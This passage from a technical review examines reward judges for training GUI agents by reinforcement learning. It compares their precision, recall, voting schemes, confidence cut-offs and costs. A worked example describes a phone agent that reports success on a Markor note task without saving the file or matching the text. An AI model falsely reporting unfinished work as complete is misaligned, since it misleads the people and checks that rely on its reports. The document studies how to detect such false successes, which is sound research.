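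Cui and colleagues introduced VAGEN, a judge that can investigate after the agent has finished. If the screenshots don't show whether the agent succeeded, VAGEN can run commands, inspect files or operate the computer itself. The researchers compared it with several existing judges, including PRORE (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which sends a second agent to check the state of the device.

The training comparison used about 6,000 synthetic tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 96,000 attempts per judge. That is more than 60 times as many as in the four-judge comparison by Li and colleagues. The agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later version of the one in ZeroGUI, and it was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld.

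The precision and recall below were measured against human labels on attempts by the same agent before training, and every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together with the accuracy figures, they imply that people counted roughly 30% of these attempts as successes, and the false-positive rates are calculated from that estimate.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted | Success rate after training |
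|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 88.5% | 90.1% | 5% | 34.3% |
| PRORE | 80.2% | 81.7% | 9% | 30.5% |
| ZeroGUI-style | 76.6% | 79.4% | 10% | below PRORE |
| FullTrajEval (ZeroGUI-style plus the action history) | 74.8% | 76.9% | 11% | below PRORE |
| WebRL-style (final screenshot and action history) | 76.6% | 56.2% | 7% | below both of the previous two |

Every agent trained with a judge scored above the untrained agent's 22.4%. The agent trained with VAGEN scored 3.8 points higher than the one trained with PRORE, a difference of about 14 tasks. VAGEN has both the best precision and the best recall, so this difference doesn't show which of the two matters more.

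In the lower half of the table, the WebRL-style judge has the same precision as the ZeroGUI-style judge but misses more than twice as many successes, and it trained a worse agent. FullTrajEval has slightly lower precision than the WebRL-style judge and accepts more failures, but it trained a better agent because it also recognised far more successes.

J predicts both results. It is about 0.49 for the WebRL-style judge, 0.66 for FullTrajEval and 0.69 for the ZeroGUI-style judge. Cui and colleagues also argue that judges with many false negatives reject many of a weak agent's rare successes, which are its most useful training signal. However, the judges receive different evidence, so they probably differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as the number.

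The success rates after training come from the benchmark's scripts, which are stricter than the human labellers. The untrained agent's success rate was 22.4% under the scripts, compared with 30% under the human labels, and VAGEN's precision measured against the scripts was only 61.9%. If the scripts reject some kinds of real success more than others, the comparison between trained agents could be biased.

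The three studies use the name "ZeroGUI" for different judges, so a precision figure from one study can't be combined with a ZeroGUI result from another. The original judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B with all the screenshots and four queries, and it had a precision of 61.5%. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B with two screenshots and measured a precision of 85.5%. Cui and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 15 screenshots and measured 76.6% on one agent's attempts and 87.1% on another's.

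### How strong is the direct evidence?

Testing whether precision matters more than recall requires pairs of judges in which one has better precision and the other better recall. The table lists eight such comparisons from the reinforcement learning runs in the three studies, with each judge's precision and recall. The precision and recall figures for Li and colleagues are for phone attempts only.

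| Study | Judge with higher precision | Judge with higher recall | Better agent came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | four queries (61.5, 51.1) | one query (53.7, 61.7) | higher precision, by 1.6 points |
| Yang and colleagues | without responses (53.7, 61.7) | with responses (44.3, 74.5) | higher precision, by 1.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | four queries (61.5, 51.1) | with responses (44.3, 74.5) | higher precision, by 3.2 |
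| Li and colleagues, 4B agent | OS-Themis, 8B model (92.8, 78.6) | ZeroGUI-style (79.3, 89.8) | higher precision, by 4.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B agent | OS-Themis, 8B model (92.8, 78.6) | ZeroGUI-style (79.3, 89.8) | higher precision, by 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues, 4B agent | SEAgent (85.7, 18.4) | ZeroGUI-style (79.3, 89.8) | higher precision, by 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B agent | SEAgent (85.7, 18.4) | ZeroGUI-style (79.3, 89.8) | higher recall, by 1.7 |
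| Cui and colleagues | WebRL-style (76.6, 56.2) | FullTrajEval (74.8, 76.9) | higher recall |

In six of eight comparisons, the agent trained on the more precise judge did better. It did better in all five comparisons where that judge's precision was 8 to 17 points higher and its recall 11 to 23 points lower. In the other three, precision was only 2 to 6 points higher and recall was 21 to 71 points lower, and the agent trained on the more precise judge did better once.

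J / σ correctly predicts the winner in seven of the eight comparisons, if we assume a 30% success rate for the attempts that Yang and colleagues labelled. The exception is SEAgent's two-task lead on the 4B agent. The results give some support to trading a little recall for a larger gain in precision, but they don't show that false positives do more harm than J / σ already predicts. They are also weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because several share the same agents, judges and test tasks.

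Other studies of GUI rewards don't add much on this question. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B for AndroidWorld, raising its success rate from 32.8% to 37.0% with one reward at the end of each attempt and to 40.5% with a reward at each step. That experiment varied when the agent received its reward, not how precise the judge was. The 3.5-point difference between the two reward schedules is as large as most of the gaps between judges, so a comparison of judges has to keep the timing of rewards the same.

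Dai and colleagues report that PRORE judged 93.7% of phone attempts correctly on average, and that it raised agents' success rates by up to 22.4% by deciding when they should retry a task. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, OS-Themis improved two agents by 8.6 and 5.8 points with up to three attempts per task. In these tests, a false positive ends one task too early but doesn't change the agent. A judge that works well for retries could therefore be a poor source of rewards if it repeatedly accepts the same kind of failure.

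A cleaner experiment would start with AndroidWorld's scripts, which are much more accurate than most judges, and flip a chosen share of their verdicts during training. This would change only the number of false positives and false negatives, keeping the evidence, the model and the cost of judging the same. Researchers have done this with unit tests for code, but none of the three GUI studies did. The test set would also have to be much larger. If two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, it takes about 2,000 tasks to bring the standard error of the difference down to one percentage point. Each judge would need several training runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

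## Do confidence thresholds, repeated votes and several judges raise precision?

A developer may be able to reduce false positives without a better judge by rewarding only the attempts that the current judge accepts with high confidence or accepts several times in a row. Another method is to reward only the attempts that several different judges all accept. These methods can raise precision, but they usually lower recall. The gain in precision is much smaller than it would be if errors were independent, because judges repeat their own mistakes and share many of them with other judges.

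### Moving the cut-off

Many judges can give a score as well as a verdict, either the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or a number it writes in its answer. The developer then gives the reward only if the score is above a cut-off.

For example, suppose that a judge has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate when the cut-off is 0.5. The other rows of this table are invented, but they show what typically happens as the cut-off rises:

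| Cut-off | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if the agent succeeds 50% of the time | Precision if it succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 8% | 90% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2% | 96% | 74% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off moves the judge along its curve, but only a better judge has a higher curve. Raising the cut-off doesn't always raise precision. If the judge gives its highest scores to the most convincing failures, a higher cut-off mainly removes real successes.

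*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a score of this kind to train web agents. Its judge is a language model that reads the instruction, the agent's past actions and the code of the final page, but no screenshots. The judge gives a reward if "YES" is more probable than "NO", which amounts to a fixed cut-off of one half. It agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts, compared with 70.5% to 73.3% for three judges based on GPT-4. The paper reports only accuracy, so it is unclear how much a higher cut-off would have raised precision.

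*VLAW* (2026), a study of robot training, raised its judge's confidence threshold. The judge, a small vision-language model that watches 16 frames of each attempt, passed too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that they labelled by hand. The sample is small, and the robot tasks may be easier to judge from images than GUI tasks, where the decisive detail can be one digit.

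The probability also contains information that a plain verdict lacks. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which introduces a reward model that checks a web agent's progress against a checklist, found that using the probability of a single answer gave significantly better results than using the word itself, especially for whole trajectories. This may not hold for a judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability will often be close to 0 or 1.

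### Is the judge's confidence reliable?

A judge is calibrated if its scores match the real success rates, so that, for example, 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 are successes. A cut-off works even with an uncalibrated judge if successes generally score higher than failures and the developer has a labelled sample for choosing the value. Without such a sample, the developer has to treat the scores as success rates, so the judge needs to be calibrated.

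A judge calibrated on one agent becomes miscalibrated when the agent's success rate changes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its attempts that score 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time starts with odds nine times lower. If successes and failures still produce the same scores, a score of 0.8 now means odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of success. A cut-off chosen on a strong agent's attempts will therefore let through far more false rewards than expected when training a weak one.

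*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on stated confidence. Its judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reads a text version of the final web page and states the probability that the task is complete. Its verdicts matched human labels 81.7% of the time overall, but 93.1% when it gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Among those verdicts, precision was 87% and recall was 82%.

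These figures imply that about 23% of the confidently judged attempts were successes and that the judge accepted only about 4% of the failures. The 82% recall excludes any success about which the judge was not confident, so the share of all successes that it confidently accepted must be lower. The test covered tasks on only 100 websites, so it probably included few successes.

Trabucco and colleagues had agents attempt tasks on 150,000 websites and kept only the attempts that the judge accepted with full confidence, about 17% of the total. After they removed others, including very short attempts and those with server errors, 7,463 remained for training and testing. They could discard 95% of the data because they used the rest for imitation and could generate more. Their main experiments compare this data with human demonstrations, not with data filtered at a lower cut-off, so they don't show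 how much the strict filter contributed.

The confidence that vision-language models state may also be unreliable. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asked models to solve problems and then rate their confidence in what they saw and in how they reasoned, each from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of the answer that came before the ratings, Qwen3-VL-8B's visual confidence rating barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. Training the model to be better calibrated raised this to between 70% and 79%. If a confidence score stays the same when the reasoning changes, it can't be used to tell whether that reasoning was sound.

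Sun and colleagues found a related problem when they asked judges to rate how efficient successful attempts were and how well the actions matched the instruction. The judges ranked the attempts better than they scored them, and often gave the top rating regardless of the attempt. Even the best judge, GPT-5.5, scored only 66.7% on a ranking measure where guessing gives 50%. These ratings measured quality rather than confidence in a verdict, but they are another reason to set cut-offs using labelled attempts instead of taking the judges' scores at face value.

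### Three ways to count votes

Developers can also obtain a score by querying the judge several times with the same question and counting the "success" verdicts. The judge's output must be somewhat random, or every answer would be the same. Yang and colleagues query their judge four times at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary.

The three common voting rules are different cut-offs on that count. "Any" pays a reward if at least one query accepts the attempt, "majority" if more than half do, and "all", or unanimous voting, only if every query does. Let *a* be the chance that one query accepts an attempt and *k* the number of queries. If the queries are independent, the chance that the vote accepts the attempt is

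- any: 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ
- all: aᵏ
- majority: the sum of the chances of every count above k/2, which is 3a² − 2a³ for three queries and 4a³ − 3a⁴ for four.

Using recall for *a* gives the recall of the vote, and using the false-positive rate gives the vote's false-positive rate. For a judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, four independent queries would have these results:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if the agent succeeds 10% of the time |
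|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| Any of four | 99.99% | 59% | 16% |
| Majority of four | 95% | 2.7% | 79% |
| All four | 66% | 0.16% | 98% |

Unanimous voting looks very effective here because it removes more than 99% of the false positives and loses about a quarter of the accepted successes. Majority voting lowers both error rates. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently.

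Real judges often violate both conditions. Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 97.5% of the hardest failures in OSReward, all of which it should have rejected. A majority vote among repeated queries would make such a judge slightly more likely to accept those failures, because most of the votes would be wrong.

### Why four votes remove so few errors

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, requiring four unanimous queries instead of one raised precision from 53.7% to 61.5% and lowered recall from 61.7% to 51.1%. If the queries had been independent, recall would have dropped to 14.5%, and precision would have risen to about 96%, assuming 30% of the labelled attempts were successes.

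The votes were far from independent. The three additional queries removed about 40% of the false positives and 17% of the true positives, figures that follow from the published precision and recall regardless of the success rate. If the queries had been independent, they would have removed 77% of the true positives and an even larger share of the false positives.

Repeated votes may remove few false positives because the judge is more likely to err on some attempts than on others. For example, a 20% false-positive rate could come from two groups of failed attempts. In 15% of failures, an unsaved file looks saved, and the judge accepts the attempt every time. In the other 85%, each vote has about a 1 in 17 chance of accepting the attempt. Requiring four unanimous votes would eliminate nearly all the errors in the second group but none in the first, so the false-positive rate would fall to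 about 15%, and even a hundred votes would leave it there. If every failure had the same 20% chance of being accepted on each independent vote, four votes would cut the rate to 0.16%.

Yang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.76 between the judge's verdicts on the same successful attempt under the beta-binomial model, which allows each attempt to have its own chance of acceptance. If 30% of attempts succeed, the correlation for failures would be about 0.7. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but both are well above zero.

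Sun and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they reran a judge on the same input with some randomness, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. If errors in the two runs had been independent, about 18% would have changed at Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, and 26% at the average rates across all judges. Most errors must therefore recur when the same judge is run again.

Li and colleagues tested all three voting rules on OGRBench, using OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B and increasing the number of voters. With unanimous voting, precision rose steadily and then levelled off, while recall kept falling almost linearly. Shared errors would explain why precision levelled off. Once voting has removed the failures that the model judges inconsistently, additional voters reject more successes but few of the remaining failures.

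The majority vote kept accuracy fairly stable, but its recall dropped whenever the number of voters was even, because a tie counts as a rejection. If each vote had 90% recall and the votes were independent, majority votes with one, two, three and four voters would have recalls of 90%, 81%, 97% and 95%.

The "any" rule, which accepts a trajectory if at least one vote does, raised recall and lowered precision, but it also slightly improved accuracy. OS-Themis is a strict judge that misses about 18% of successes and accepts about 6% of failures, so on a balanced benchmark most of its errors are missed successes, which the rule reduces. With a lenient judge, the same rule would probably lower accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend unanimous voting for building clean fine-tuning data and the "any" rule for a first screening that a later filter will correct. They did not train agents with these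 votes.

### Checking each screen until one passes

DigiRL accepts an attempt as soon as one screenshot appears to show the goal, which works like an "any" vote with one vote per screen. If the judge wrongly accepts a screen from a failed attempt 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, a failed attempt with 20 screens has a 33% chance of earning a false reward.

The rule helps with tasks whose result disappears from view. If an agent sends a text message and returns to the home screen, checking every screen can still find the sent message. But the rule can accept a screen that only looks complete for a moment, such as one showing a note that the agent has typed but not saved. Sun and colleagues found that failed attempts are much longer than successful ones, so the rule gives the judge more chances to make a mistake on the attempts it should reject.

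Li and colleagues ran this rule and their two-screenshot version of the ZeroGUI judge with the same eight models on OGRBench:

| | Check each screen until one passes | Judge the last two screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, eight models | 61.3% | 85.8% |
| Average precision without GPT-5-mini | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| Precision with Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.6% | 85.5% |
| Recall with Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.0% | 70.9% |
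| Failures accepted with Qwen3-VL-235B | 34% | 12% |

The average of 61.3% exaggerates the problem because it counts GPT-5-mini's precision as zero. That model accepted no attempts under DigiRL's rule, so its precision is undefined. Excluding it shrinks the gap between the two methods from about 25 points to 16, which is still large.

An "any" vote should at least raise recall, and it did for four of the five Qwen models. Recall fell slightly for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 59.9% to 9.6% for GPT-5. A likely explanation is that a strict model needs to compare several screens before it accepts an attempt, and DigiRL's rule shows it one state at a time. The two setups therefore differ in what the judge sees as well as in how votes are counted.

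### Different judges and the option to abstain

A different model or prompt might catch mistakes that a judge repeats. *CUARewardBench* tests this with Unanimous Prompt Ensemble (UPE), which combines three verdicts on each desktop attempt. Two come from GLM-4.5V-106B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B using the stricter of the benchmark's two prompts, and the third comes from GLM-4.5V using the more lenient prompt, taken from ZeroGUI. UPE returns a verdict if all three agree and abstains otherwise.

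The benchmark has 139 successes and 133 failures. These counts, reconstructed from the published percentages, show what each additional verdict contributed:

| Verdicts that must all be "success" | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, strict prompt | 107 | 22 | 82.9% |
| The same judge, run twice | 91 | 17 | 84.3% |
| GLM and Qwen, strict prompt | 82 | 9 | 90.1% |
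| GLM and Qwen, strict prompt, plus GLM, lenient prompt | 79 | 9 | 89.8% |

Running the same judge a second time removed five false positives and 16 true positives. Using Qwen as the second judge instead removed 13 false positives and 25 true positives, so it lost far fewer true positives for each false positive removed. But the two models still shared many errors. Nine failures passed both judges, whereas only about four would have if the models' errors had been independent.

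Adding the lenient verdict did not improve precision, but it made rejections more reliable, because a judge that accepts almost everything rarely rejects a real success. With two verdicts, 84.2% of the attempts that both rejected were failures. With the lenient verdict added, this share, called the negative predictive value, rose to 93.3%.

UPE returned a verdict on 178 of the 272 attempts, a coverage of 65%. Of the 94 on which it abstained, 54 were successes and 40 were failures. Its 89.8% precision therefore applies only to attempts on which several judges readily agreed. That figure is based on 88 accepted attempts, so it is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. On tasks in LibreOffice Writer, only four of the seven accepted attempts were real successes. Lin and colleagues designed the combination after studying the individual judges on the same benchmark, so it may do less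 well on new attempts.

UPE accepts 56.8% of successes and 6.8% of failures. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, UPE's precision at these rates would be 48%, compared with 34% for the single GLM judge with the strict prompt.

### What to do with an abstention

In rejection fine-tuning, an abstention has the same effect as a rejection, because the developer trains only on accepted attempts.

GRPO needs a reward for every attempt it uses. If the developer treats abstentions as failures, 60 of the 139 successes get no reward, and UPE's Youden's index (J) is 0.50. If the developer instead removes the abstentions from the group before calculating the advantages, UPE has 93% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on the remaining attempts, for a J of 0.83. Removing them makes the rewards much more accurate but discards a third of the attempts. The agent then learns nothing from the attempts that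 are hardest to judge, which may be the ones where it is trying something new. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that UPE might discard valuable examples and that they have not tested it in reinforcement learning.

Another possibility is to give a disputed attempt a partial reward, such as 0.5. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest weighting rewards by the judges' confidence, but leave this to future work. With GRPO, a partial reward can have the same effect as a full one. If one attempt in a group of eight gets 0.5 and the other seven get 0, the disputed attempt has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had received a full reward. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the reduction. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so it doesn't have this problem.

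The developer can also send disputed attempts to a stronger judge, a person or a script that checks the device. For example, one CUARewardBench task is to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, and no screenshot shows the final file size. A script can read the file size, which more judges couldn't determine from the same screenshots.

### Why a majority adds only about one point

OSReward seems to contradict the UPE results. Sun and colleagues report that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much. They conclude that adding judges is no substitute for using a better one.

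The two studies agree about majority voting. A majority vote over CUARewardBench's three verdicts, used in place of UPE, was 83.1% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the best single judge. UPE looks better because it can leave disputed cases undecided, while a majority vote has to decide them.

Sun and colleagues measured an average kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If both judges are right 89.5% of the time, like the best ones on OSReward, a kappa of 0.71 means that they agree on about 86% of attempts. They would both be wrong on about 3.3%, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

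A developer who kept only the verdicts on which such a pair agreed would therefore have about 96% accuracy on 86% of the attempts. If each judge were right 88% of the time, accuracy on those attempts would be about 94%. A forced verdict on the remaining attempts is much less reliable, because exactly one of the two judges is wrong about each of them. A majority vote of three judges with independent errors could reach 97% accuracy overall, but a vote of the actual judges raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

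Sun and colleagues used this kind of filter to create training data for OS-Shepherd, their own family of judges. They collected verdicts from several strong models, varying the number of screenshots, and kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the attempts passed, compared with 65% for UPE. The share is probably higher because the judges are stronger and agree more often, and CUARewardBench also leaves out the easiest and hardest tasks.

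They also found that on 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, and they see this as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts could help. This is weak evidence, because a pool with one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would always include the right verdict but give no information about which one it was. Some of the OSReward judges accept almost everything and others are strict, so a figure near 99% is unsurprising.

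Research on judges of written text has measured how quickly additional judges lose their value. A common formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.76, the estimate above for Yang and colleagues' judge on successful attempts, four queries are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges is worth no more than 1/ρ votes.

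*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The correlation was more extreme in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), at 0.96 among three models predicting stock movements. Their majority vote was therefore only 59.9% accurate, roughly the same as a single model, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent votes.

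GUI judges could be more or less correlated than these models, because screenshots introduce new kinds of errors but also omit the same facts for every judge. The CUARewardBench results suggest that adding a second model helps more than running the same model again, and that the benefit shrinks quickly after that.

### What extra verdicts cost

In Sun and colleagues' example of a training run with 51,200 attempts, four Claude Opus 4.8 verdicts per attempt would raise the cost of judging from about $4,000 to $16,000. A panel of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a third judge would cost at least $6,300, and a majority vote would gain about one point of accuracy. Longer reasoning is a poor substitute because it improved the weakest judge by a few points but barely improved the best ones.

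Unanimous voting over four queries can use fewer than four per attempt, because the developer can stop at the first rejection. If a judge has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the judge accepts only 27% of attempts on the first query. The average number of queries per attempt is then about 1.5 if the errors are independent, and at most 1.8 if they are perfectly correlated. A majority vote saves fewer queries because a single rejection doesn't decide the outcome.

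The same idea works with a cheaper judge and a more expensive one. OS-Shepherd-9B, an open-weights model with nine billion parameters, could judge all 51,200 attempts for about $68. On OSReward, it accepts 86.6% of successes and 14% of failures. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, OS-Shepherd-9B would send about 21% of the attempts to Claude Opus 4.8, bringing the total cost to roughly $920. The pair could not accept more failures than Claude Opus 4.8 alone, but it would miss every success that OS-Shepherd-9B rejected.

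OS-Shepherd uses a panel of judges only to produce training data for a smaller judge. It fine-tunes a small model on the verdicts of several strong judges, filtered by agreement, and then trains it further on failures that look like successes. This reduced the 9B model's false-positive rate from 40% to 14%, while recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The reported results combine both stages, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in false positives came from the agreement filter.

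*OpenWebRL* (2026), a study of web agents that work from screenshots, used a simpler version of this approach. To reduce the cost of using GPT-4.1, the default judge, the researchers trained an 8B judge on its verdicts for 12,500 varied attempts. A small judge trained on a single model's verdicts will probably repeat that model's systematic errors. An agreement filter removes the errors that other judges catch, but if the whole panel accepts attempts that leave a file unsaved, the small judge will learn to accept them too.

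## How strict can a judge be before the agent stops learning?

A developer can build strictness into the judge itself instead of adding thresholds or votes to an existing one. They can design the judge to look for reasons to reject an attempt, or train it on failures that look like successes. Both methods remove false positives but also make the judge reject more real successes. The developer can give up only so much recall, because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

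### A judge that looks for overlooked failures

OS-Themis, the judging system that Li and colleagues built, splits the work between four roles, each played by a vision-language model:

1. The selector reads the record of the attempt and picks milestones, the steps on which success depends. For each one, it writes a criterion describing what the screen should show.
2. The verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone and passes or fails it.
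3. The reviewer looks for problems that the first two missed, such as a requirement that no milestone covers. The selector and verifier then check each problem. There are at most two rounds of review.
4. The final judge reads the whole exchange and gives a reward of 0 or 1.

In one example, a phone agent has to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in Markor, a text editor. The agent opens the note, types "Hello, world!" with a lower-case w, and reports success without saving the file. The selector picks four milestones: opening the app, opening the note, placing the cursor at the top and inserting the text. The verifier passes all four and wrongly describes the capitalization as correct.

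The selector had copied the agent's wrong spelling into its criterion, so the verifier checked for the text the agent typed instead of the text the task required. No milestone covered saving the file. The final judge accepted the attempt when it ruled without the reviewer's input. When the reviewer went first, it raised three problems: the lower-case letter, the unsaved file and the position of the cursor. After the selector and verifier checked them, the final judge rejected the attempt.

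This takes about 14 model calls and two minutes per attempt. Li and colleagues consider the delay negligible because collecting a batch of attempts takes them about 57 minutes and the judging runs in parallel.

### What each check costs in recall

Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing or changing one part at a time and testing the result on OGRBench. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. J is recall minus the false-positive rate.

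| Version of OS-Themis | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with a critical reviewer | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6% | 0.76 |
| Reviewer gives advice instead | 88.7% | 86.4% | 11% | 0.76 |
| No reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 15% | 0.74 |
| No written criterion for each milestone | 84.6% | 90.0% | 16% | 0.74 |
| No selector, so the verifier checks every step | 79.7% | 88.9% | 22% | 0.67 |
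| No verifier, so every milestone counts as passed | 77.2% | 90.1% | 26% | 0.64 |
| No final judge, so every milestone must pass | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.04 |

Adding a reviewer that gives advice lowers recall by 2.0 points and the false-positive rate by 3.7 points. Making that reviewer critical lowers recall by another 4.1 points and the false-positive rate by another 4.6. This second change barely affects J, so whether it helps depends on the agent. It should speed up learning for an agent that usually fails and slow it slightly for one that usually succeeds. Li and colleagues chose the critical reviewer because they wanted as few false positives as possible.

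Without its final judge, OS-Themis accepts an attempt only if every milestone passes, and it rejects 95% of real successes. Li and colleagues explain that agents often make a mistake and then recover, so an attempt can fail a milestone and still complete the task. This rule also rejects more successes as the number of milestones grows. OS-Themis selects about seven per attempt, and if each had a 90% chance of passing in a successful attempt, independently of the others, only 48% of successes would pass all seven.

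This version isn't more precise either. It accepted only about 39 trajectories, four of them failures, so its precision is uncertain by about five points and could be the same as the complete system's. Passing every milestone doesn't guarantee success when the milestones leave out a requirement. In the note example, all four original milestones passed even though the agent had failed.

Li and colleagues also started with a small model (Qwen3-VL-8B) in all four roles and replaced it in one role at a time with a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-235B:

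| Role with the larger model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Selector | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Reviewer | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Final judge | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Verifier | 88.9% | 74.1% |

A stronger reviewer raised precision at the expense of recall, and a stronger final judge did the opposite. Only a stronger verifier raised both. This makes sense because the verifier reads the screenshots most closely, while the reviewer and final judge mainly decide how much doubt to tolerate.

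### Training a judge on false successes

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, OS-Shepherd, on 96,600 examples of strong judges' reasoning and verdicts, but it still accepted many failed attempts that the agent reported as complete. When OS-Shepherd judged the same attempt repeatedly, it often got some of the verdicts right. The researchers collected these cases and used GRPO to reinforce the right verdicts.

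They trained a 9B and a 35B version. The table compares each with the untrained model on OSReward and its difficult subset, OSReward-Hard.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, untrained | 98.9% | 40.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| 9B, trained | 86.6% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% |
| 35B, untrained | 92.4% | 25.5% | 83.7% | 63.1% |
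| 35B, trained | 85.0% | 13.8% | 68.6% | 39.9% |

The false-positive rate fell by more than recall in every comparison, so training improved the judges as well as making them stricter. J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, rose from 0.59 to 0.73 for the 9B model, but only from 0.67 to 0.71 for the 35B model. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, these rates imply that training the 9B model raises the share of its rewards that go to real successes from 22% to 41%.

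On three other benchmarks, which use scripted checkers, Sun and colleagues found that the trained judges caught more failures but recognised somewhat fewer successes, leaving balanced accuracy roughly the same. They call this a "relocated operating point". On those benchmarks, training mostly traded recall for precision.

### How much recall can the agent do without?

Suppose a judge never accepts a failure, and the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The agent learns from a group of eight attempts only if the judge accepts at least one of them, which has a probability of

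1 − (1 − 0.1 × recall)⁸

The last column below measures how strongly an average update favours success. It is the average advantage of a success minus that of a failure, counting groups without a reward as zero. All the numbers in this part are calculated and assume that the judge's errors are random.

| Recall | Groups with a reward | Attempts needed per group with a reward | Average push towards success |
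|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 14 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 53% | 15 | 2.12 |
| 70% | 44% | 18 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 34% | 24 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 4% | 204 | 0.13 |

Learning slows as the judge misses more successes, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops. The training signal shrinks almost in proportion to recall, so the agent learns about half as fast when the judge misses half the successes. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, randomly rejecting half of all right answers also slowed training but left the final accuracy about the same.

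A slowdown can still make training impractical. Li and colleagues took 57 minutes to collect a batch. To get as many rewarded groups as a perfect judge would in that time, a judge with 50% recall would need about 96 minutes of attempts, and one with 5% recall would need nearly 14 hours. Li and colleagues warn that very low recall also makes updates more variable and may limit how good the agent becomes. They conclude from their derivation that recall should be traded for precision once recall is "sufficiently high", but they give no threshold.

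One way to find a limit is to compare the strict judge with a lenient one, which in this table has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. The table shows the recall a judge with no false positives would need to match the lenient judge, again with groups of eight.

| Agent's success rate | Recall needed to match the average push | Recall needed to match the push relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
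| 10% | 57% | 24% |
| 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 90% | 77% | 82% |

The two columns differ because the lenient judge produces noisier updates. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, 92% of groups lead to an update under the lenient judge, and most of the rewards in those groups go to failures. The strict judge leaves most groups without an update. The last column accounts for this by dividing the push by the typical size of the advantages (their root mean square). It is the better guide if the developer can compensate for smaller updates with a higher learning rate.

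A judge that never accepts failures could therefore miss at least four in ten of a weak agent's successes and still teach it as well as the lenient judge does. If the agent usually succeeds, the judge can miss only a much smaller share before it teaches worse than the lenient one. Real judges can also miss less than this, because even the strict ones accept some failures.

### Which successes does a strict judge reject?

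The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any success. In practice, strict judges mostly reject unusual ones.

OSReward-Hard contains 86 of the 440 successes in OSReward, including tasks that the agent completed by a convoluted route. Training OS-Shepherd-9B lowered its recall by 31 points on these hard successes and by about 8 points, from 99% to 92%, on the 354 ordinary ones. GPT-5.2, one of the strictest judges that Sun and colleagues tested, accepts about 83% of ordinary successes and 30% of hard ones.

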